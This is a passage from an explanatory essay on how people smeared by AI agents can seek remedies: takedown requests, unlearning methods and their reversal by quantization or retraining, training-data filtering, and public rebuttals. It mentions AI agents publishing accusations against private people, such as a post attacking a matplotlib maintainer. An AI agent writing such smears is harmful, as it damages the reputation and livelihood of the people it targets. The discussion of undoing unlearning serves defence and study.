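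Requiring an example is reasonable because the company has to reproduce the problem before it can fix it. But someone who is accused only in an employer's conversation with an AI system can't supply one. None of these companies seems to publish how many requests it grants or which remedy it uses, so it is hard to tell what a successful applicant gets.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission recorded the amicable settlement of a complaint against an AI company (DPC, 2026). The company searched its training data for the complainant's verified email address and didn't find it. It also agreed to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content connected to their account. An email address is easy to search for because it belongs to one person, but hundreds of people may share a name, so a page that attacks someone by name alone is much harder to filter.

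### How unlearning works

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something usually prepares two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains a sample of what it should keep. In one simple method, further training tries to make the following number as small as possible:

total loss = error on the retain set − λ × error on the forget set

Ordinary training only reduces a model's errors. Because of the minus sign, this version also rewards the model for getting the forget set wrong. The factor λ sets the strength of that reward. If λ is too small, the model keeps the accusation, and if it is too large, the model may start to write nonsense. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or disrupt its internal calculations when the unwanted subject comes up.

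Ideally, a model made to forget some of its training data would behave as if it had never seen that data. Retraining a large model without the data just to make this comparison is too expensive, so researchers use small artificial tests. In a well-known one, TOFU, Maini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then tried to make the model forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors, and compared it with a model that had never learned about those authors. None of the basic methods they tried worked well.

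Developers would need a wider set of checks to confirm that a model has unlearned an accusation. The model should stop repeating the accusation however the question is worded, and should still say that Shambaugh maintains matplotlib. It should also stop acting on the accusation, and direct questions may not reveal whether it has. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, corrected models named the right capitals when asked directly but still led the program in the game to the wrong ones. The experiments used corrective training rather than unlearning, but a developer who only asks the model about Shambaugh could be misled in the same way.

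### Why removed facts come back

Unlearning often suppresses a fact without erasing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) shows this using quantization, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer digits. Models trained to forget certain material while keeping their other abilities still retained 21% of that material on average, and 83% after the researchers reduced the weights to four bits. Unlearning had changed many weights so slightly that rounding removed the change.

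A little further training can also bring back facts that a model has unlearned. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the second group, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

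These attacks matter most for models that anyone can download, since an employer who uses ChatGPT can't retrain it. For a hosted assistant, suppressing an accusation may be enough, provided the company checks again that it is still suppressed after quantizing or updating the model.

Researchers have found unlearning methods that are harder to reverse, but they take more computing. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that has unlearned. The result resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on clean data, with 60 to 80% of the computing. That is a meaningful saving for a developer removing a whole area of dangerous knowledge, but the method still takes far too much computing to use for one person's complaint.

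None of these studies removed a single accusation against a private person. Doing so could be easier than removing a whole subject, because it involves less information, but it could also damage the model's knowledge of the accused person or of others with the same name. In most smears by agents, there may be nothing to unlearn, so a developer should first check whether the model learned the accusation.

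### Cleaning the data before training

The surest way to keep an accusation out of a model's weights is to filter it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach by removing text about biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. A model trained without the Rathbun post could likewise repeat its accusation after a web search.

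No company will retrain a large model for one complaint, but AI companies regularly train new models. The EDPB suggests that developers leave some time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object, and that they keep an opt-out list. These measures would help a target who learns of an attack within weeks. Someone who learns of it two years later may have to wait for the next model, and older models may remain in use, especially those that people have already downloaded.

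The developer also has to choose which pages to remove. Deleting every page that names Shambaugh would also remove his rebuttal and much of matplotlib's public history. Deleting only the pages that contain the accusation would still remove the rebuttal, because it quotes the accusation. Removing just the source post and its exact copies by URL would keep the rebuttal and the project's history, but it would also leave rewritten accounts of the accusation in the data.

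### Answering in public

A rebuttal is the only one of the five measures that a target can carry out alone, without a form, a lawyer or a company's decision. An assistant can use the rebuttal as soon as it can find and open the page. Grok could describe the hot-dog hoax correctly within weeks, once other people had written about it. Nobody seems to have measured how much one reply by a private person changes an assistant's answers.

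A rebuttal also puts the accusation online again. Seven web pages are about the dental technician, and one of them is the attack. If she publishes an eighth called "I did not falsify records", a search for her name will return two pages that connect her with falsified records. Quoting the attack at length could make things worse, because repeated text can sway a model. Even a model that learns from the denial may still connect her with falsified records.

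If nobody appears to have found the supplier's post, she may do better not to reply publicly. She can ask the supplier and the host to remove it, and keep her evidence ready in case an employer asks. If the post already appears in search results or an assistant's answers, she has much less to lose by replying. The title and first sentence of her reply should state who made the accusation and what is wrong with it, and AI crawlers should be able to open the page.

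Shambaugh had the knowledge, the time and the public evidence to do most of this. The technician may have good evidence but be unable to publish it, because the records that would clear her contain patient information. She also faces a program that can answer each reply in minutes at almost no cost.

The laboratory that employs her could reply on her behalf with a short statement confirming that it had checked the records, without revealing their contents. Another employer would have more reason to believe this than her own denial, and she wouldn't need Shambaugh's skill or audience.
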